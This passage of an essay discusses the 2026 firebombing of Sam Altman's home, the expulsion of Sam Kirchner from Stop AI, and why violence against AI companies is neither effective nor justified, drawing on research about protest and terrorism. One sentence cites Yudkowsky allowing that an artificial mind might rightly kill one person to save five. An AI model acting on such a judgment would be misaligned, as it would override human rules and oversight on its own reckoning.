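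Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder and one of attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May and faces 19 years to life if convicted, according to Newsday (2026). The two federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The United States Attorney said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

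The prosecution and defence disagree about his state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was having "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later told the court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness. In Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, she called him "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". Another prosecutor said the defendant had planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over.

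At a bail hearing in May, Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in jail as a danger to the public. By July the court had heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a California judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyers were not then seeking diversion, and that Ward attributed his actions to acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police had also been looking for a young woman who phoned his hotel on his behalf before the attack and who they thought might have helped him.

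The prosecution's and defence's accounts are partly compatible. A man with psychosis can make plans, and his fears may come partly from what he has read. Court filings describe writings in which Moreno-Gama called AI a danger to humanity. But Ward also said that Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against that danger, so the belief alone does not explain why he allegedly turned to violence.

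FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that the accused man had been active two years earlier on an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack.

### Stop AI and Sam Kirchner

PauseAI keeps its protests within the law. Activists who wanted to go further started Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area. Its members practise civil disobedience, and in February 2025 police arrested several of them for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The group forbids violence against people or property.

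In November 2025, Stop AI expelled one of its founders, Sam Kirchner, and contacted the police. The group said in a public statement that Kirchner had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to its money. It also said that he had renounced nonviolence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. According to the statement, Kirchner accepted responsibility at a meeting later on the day of the assault, and the others did not then think he was an immediate threat.

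On the morning of 21 November they found his home in Oakland unlocked and empty. OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay indoors that day because of a reported threat. Stop AI said it did not know where he was or what he intended, and that it worried he might harm himself or somebody else. He was still missing when The Atlantic published an article about him that December, and he had not publicly answered the allegations.

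Kirchner had helped found a group committed to nonviolence, and according to its members he abandoned that commitment, so movements like this one cannot count on every member to keep such a promise. But the first people to raise the alarm were activists who shared his fear of superintelligence. They knew him well enough to notice a change, and they were willing to report a friend to protect people whose work they thought might kill everyone.

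### The charge of inconsistency

Critics such as the writer in Dossier think that people like Kirchner's former colleagues are inconsistent. A woman might say that a few companies will probably kill everyone on Earth within ten years, including her children. If a gunman were walking towards her children's school, she would think it right to stop him by force, and she would despise a bystander who wrote to a newspaper instead. Yet she writes to newspapers about AI. The critics infer that she doesn't believe what she says, lacks the courage to act on it, or privately approves of violence and denies it to protect her reputation.

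She can't answer that violence is always wrong unless she is a pacifist, and few people are. She also can't say that only governments may use force, because both law and common morality let private people defend others from a murderer. Many people even admire a lone bomber, Georg Elser, a German carpenter who tried to kill Adolf Hitler with a bomb in a Munich beer hall in November 1939. Elser had judged the danger correctly when most of his countrymen had not, and Germany now honours him with memorials.

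Critics have long made the same charge against opponents of abortion who call it mass murder but condemn attacks on clinics. In both cases the critics point to a real risk. If a movement's stated beliefs imply violence and only social convention restrains its members, those who take the beliefs most seriously are dangerous.

But the argument for force has six steps, and the charge includes only one of them, that superintelligence is lethal. The woman can be certain that her children are in danger and still deny that an attack would work or that she is entitled to carry it out.

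### Why it would not stop the technology

Stopping the gunman saves the children because nobody is waiting to take his place, but AI companies routinely replace people. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it named an interim chief executive the same day. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and he returned to his job within a week. If he had stayed away, the work would have continued at OpenAI or Microsoft, and at their competitors.

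Elser, by contrast, targeted Hitler, who had concentrated power in himself and abolished every lawful way to remove him, so killing him might well have changed the course of the war. But Hitler left the hall about 13 minutes before the bomb exploded, and it killed eight other people, including a waitress.

Between 1978 and 1995, Ted Kaczynski, an American former mathematician, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs because he wanted to bring down industrial society. The personal computer and the World Wide Web spread across America in those years, and his murder of a computer shop owner did not delay either.

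An attack can also make a ban less likely. In the earlier example of a race between a worldwide prohibition and a lethal superintelligence, invented yearly rates of 0.15 and 0.10 gave the prohibition a 60 per cent chance of coming first. If an attack left the companies' speed unchanged but made politicians reluctant to be seen with campaigners, so that the rate of progress towards a ban fell to 0.12, that chance would fall to

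0.12 / (0.12 + 0.10) ≈ 55 per cent

An attacker who sincerely wanted to prevent extinction would then have made it more likely.

The title of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, sums up his version of this argument. He and Soares want a worldwide ban because if only one company stopped, the others could still build superintelligence. No private person can create such a ban by frightening an executive.

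There are objections to violence besides its ineffectiveness. Without them, a critic could rightly say that peacefulness depends on a forecast of whether violence would work, and that somebody who found a more effective kind of attack would have no reason to refrain.

### Authority and error

A person defending someone from a gunman can see the attack and does not have to decide any disputed question of science or policy. Somebody who attacks an AI company decides for everyone else how dangerous the technology is, how much risk is acceptable and who should pay for reducing it. He makes the rule, judges who has broken it and carries out the punishment, and the people he claims to protect cannot overrule him.

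Many philosophers accept a right to resist a tyrant, but critics of AI companies do not live under a government that allows no opposition. They are free to publish, sue, demonstrate and stand for office, and some legislators have introduced the bans they want. Even if the critics lose a vote or wait a long time for one, these freedoms weaken the objection that governments have failed to protect people and that authority therefore returns to individuals.

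Most of the company's employees have also done nothing that would make them liable to be killed, even on accounts of self-defence that count recklessness against a developer. A private attacker cannot reliably tell reckless engineers from those trying to make the system safe.

Yudkowsky gave a further reason in 2008, long before the present dispute, in the essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He observes that revolutionaries often seize power for the common good and then abuse it. He suggests that evolution gave people this tendency, which he calls running on "corrupted hardware". Our ancestors did well by sincerely believing that they should take charge for the good of the tribe, and then using their position for themselves. If so, a person's feeling that some terrible act would serve the greater good is weak evidence that it would, because people tend to have that feeling in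 exactly the situations where they are wrong.

Yudkowsky applies this to the standard philosophical example in which murdering one innocent person is certain to save five. He says he could never be in that position, because he could not be that certain. He allows that it might be right for an artificial mind without this flaw to kill the one. He thinks a firm rule against such acts will have better results for human beings than judging each case separately.

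However, cowardice can also bias a person's judgment. A man might tell himself that he distrusts his own reasoning when he is really afraid of prison. The argument therefore needs a reason to fear mistaken violence more than mistaken restraint. One reason is that nobody can undo a killing, whereas a court or a parliament can still act if he wrongly holds back.

The rule against killing over forecasts of catastrophe also protects the people who want AI stopped. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes could persuade an enthusiast that anybody who delays a helpful superintelligence by a month is responsible for about five million deaths. If private people may kill to prevent a catastrophe they foresee, then by the same reasoning the enthusiast may shoot campaigners for a pause. Neither side can claim that permission only for itself, because each is confident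 that its own forecast is correct. The rule lets both sides argue in public, and it lets an engineer who has doubts about his employer talk to its critics without fearing for his life.

It would not help to make an exception to the rule against murder for a killing that would save the world. Nearly everyone who has been convinced they had found such a case must have been mistaken, and an exception for people who feel sure enough would exempt the people the rule is meant to restrain.

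### The unilateralist's curse

The danger of mistakes grows with the number of people who can act alone, as in the example of the nine nuclear powers. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When the members of a well-meaning group each estimate whether a drastic step would do good, every estimate contains some error, and whoever makes the most favourable one effectively decides for the group. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value.

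Let *p* be the chance that one group wrongly decides to act and *n* the number of groups deciding independently. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to commit a harmful act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 100 groups it is about 99 per cent. To keep the total chance below 5 per cent with 100 groups, each would have to go wrong less than about once in 2,000 decisions.

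The table also covers the case in which the drastic step is a good one, where having more groups might seem to help. The figures for this case are based on each group having a 60 per cent chance of acting when it should.

| Number of groups | Chance that someone acts when the act is harmful | Chance that someone acts when the act is beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | More than 99.9% |
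| 100 | 99% | More than 99.9% |

A single group is twelve times as likely to act when it should as when it should not. With 100 groups, somebody acts almost regardless of the facts, so the groups' judgement no longer helps. If six groups out of ten had to agree first, the chance of a harmful act would be about three in a million, while the chance of a beneficial one would be 63 per cent. This is an argument for leaving the decision to an institution that has to persuade many people.

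Real groups are not independent, because they read the same books and talk to one another. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, ten groups would be no more dangerous than one. They would also give no protection, since they would all accept the same persuasive bad argument.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each person lean towards what the whole group would decide, even against his own judgement. This advice does harm when a lone dissenter is right, but it does little harm here. Thousands of people have thought about extinction from AI for years, many of them more worried than the general public, and nearly all of them have rejected violence. Someone about to be the exception has good reason to think he has miscalculated.

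### What research on violent protest has found

The best-known comparison of violent and peaceful movements is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal, through its own efforts, within about a year of its peak. Fifty-three per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attribute much of the difference to participation, because far more people will join a march than a guerrilla army, and a large crowd is more likely to include the relatives and friends of soldiers and officials.

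This does not prove that nonviolence caused the success, because people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, and violent campaigns would then have had worse prospects anyway. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) also pointed out that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots, and found that rioting often accompanied moves towards democracy. Chenoweth later reported that both kinds of campaign had succeeded less often since 2010, with the success rate falling below 34 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and falling further, to about 8 per cent, for violent ones.

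For violence against AI companies, especially by one person acting alone, studies of terrorism are a closer comparison than studies of revolutions. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the United States had designated as terrorist organisations. Together they had 42 policy objectives and achieved three, or 7 per cent. The groups that mostly attacked civilians did worst. Abrahms thinks this is because governments infer from attacks on civilians that the attackers want to destroy their society, and so see no point in making concessions. The low figure is not entirely due to the groups' methods, because some had aims that nobody would have granted to peaceful petitioners either.

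Supporters of militancy sometimes argue that extremists help a movement even if they achieve nothing themselves, because they make its moderates look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect, and there is some evidence for it. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments in which 2,772 participants read about moderate and radical factions of the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported the moderate faction more when the radical faction used tactics such as violence or destroying property than when it used milder ones. They seemed to see the moderates as less extreme by contrast.

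A study of a real protest also found a small increase in support for a moderate organisation. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The study had no comparison group of people who had not heard of the protests, and nobody was attacked in them.

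In six experiments, however, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that people supported a movement less when its protesters did harmful or highly disruptive things. This is consistent with the radical flank experiments, because a violent faction can make its own cause less popular while making a separate moderate faction more popular.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of the American civil rights era, Omar Wasow found that the Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near nonviolent protests led by black Americans. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise change how they vote months later. He concluded that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided that year's election. By contrast,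 Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that local voters became more willing to fund public schools after the Los Angeles riots of 1992.

The evidence on riots and blockades is therefore mixed, and none of these studies concerned an attempt to kill the head of a company. A radical flank effect would also require the public to distinguish violent activists from moderate ones, which is harder when news reports of a firebombing mention the suspect's history on a moderate group's forum. Even if the effect existed, it would shift an opinion poll by a few percentage points, which would not justify killing a person.

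### Whether alarming language shares the blame

After the attack on his home, Altman posted a photograph of his family and wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", FOX 11 Los Angeles reported. Those who blame the rhetoric have a reasonable argument. Writers who say that everybody will die soon and that a handful of identifiable people are causing it give a violent person nearly everything he needs except an instruction to attack. Some of their readers are young, isolated or ill. If a warning reaches a million people, each with a one in a million chance of turning violent because of it, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent, even though the writer cannot know which reader it will be.

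Experimental evidence also suggests that wording matters. Nathan Kalmoe (2014) showed Americans political messages that differed only in whether they used mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, though not among people in general. Expressing support in a survey is very different from committing an attack, but the finding is consistent with the worry about a few susceptible readers in a large audience.

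People who issue the warnings reply that the first question is whether the warnings are true. Nobody would ask a geologist to keep quiet about an eruption because a frightened resident might hurt someone. Any serious warning, including those about climate change, vaccines and war, might inflame one person in a million, so a rule against such messages would forbid most political speech. American law is far less restrictive. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1969, the state may punish advocacy only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

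Some of the warnings come from the companies' own executives. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If this belief makes people violent, the executives who have spread it share the responsibility. In Moreno-Gama's case, nobody has established what moved him from writing to violence, and if his lawyers are right about his psychosis, a different fear might have had the same result.

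A writer who has broken no law may still be morally at fault, because a careful writer can do more than the law demands. Writers can warn people that a technology may kill everyone without calling a named executive a mass murderer, which adds no information about the technology and encourages readers to think about what murderers deserve. They can also explain why violence would fail when they describe the danger, rather than waiting to condemn an attack, and give frightened readers something lawful to do. Silence about the danger might be worse for the readers most at risk of turning to violence. Someone who believes the world is ending and finds that respectable people refuse to discuss it will look for others who will, and those people may be less likely to talk him out of violence or, as Stop AI did, to call the police.
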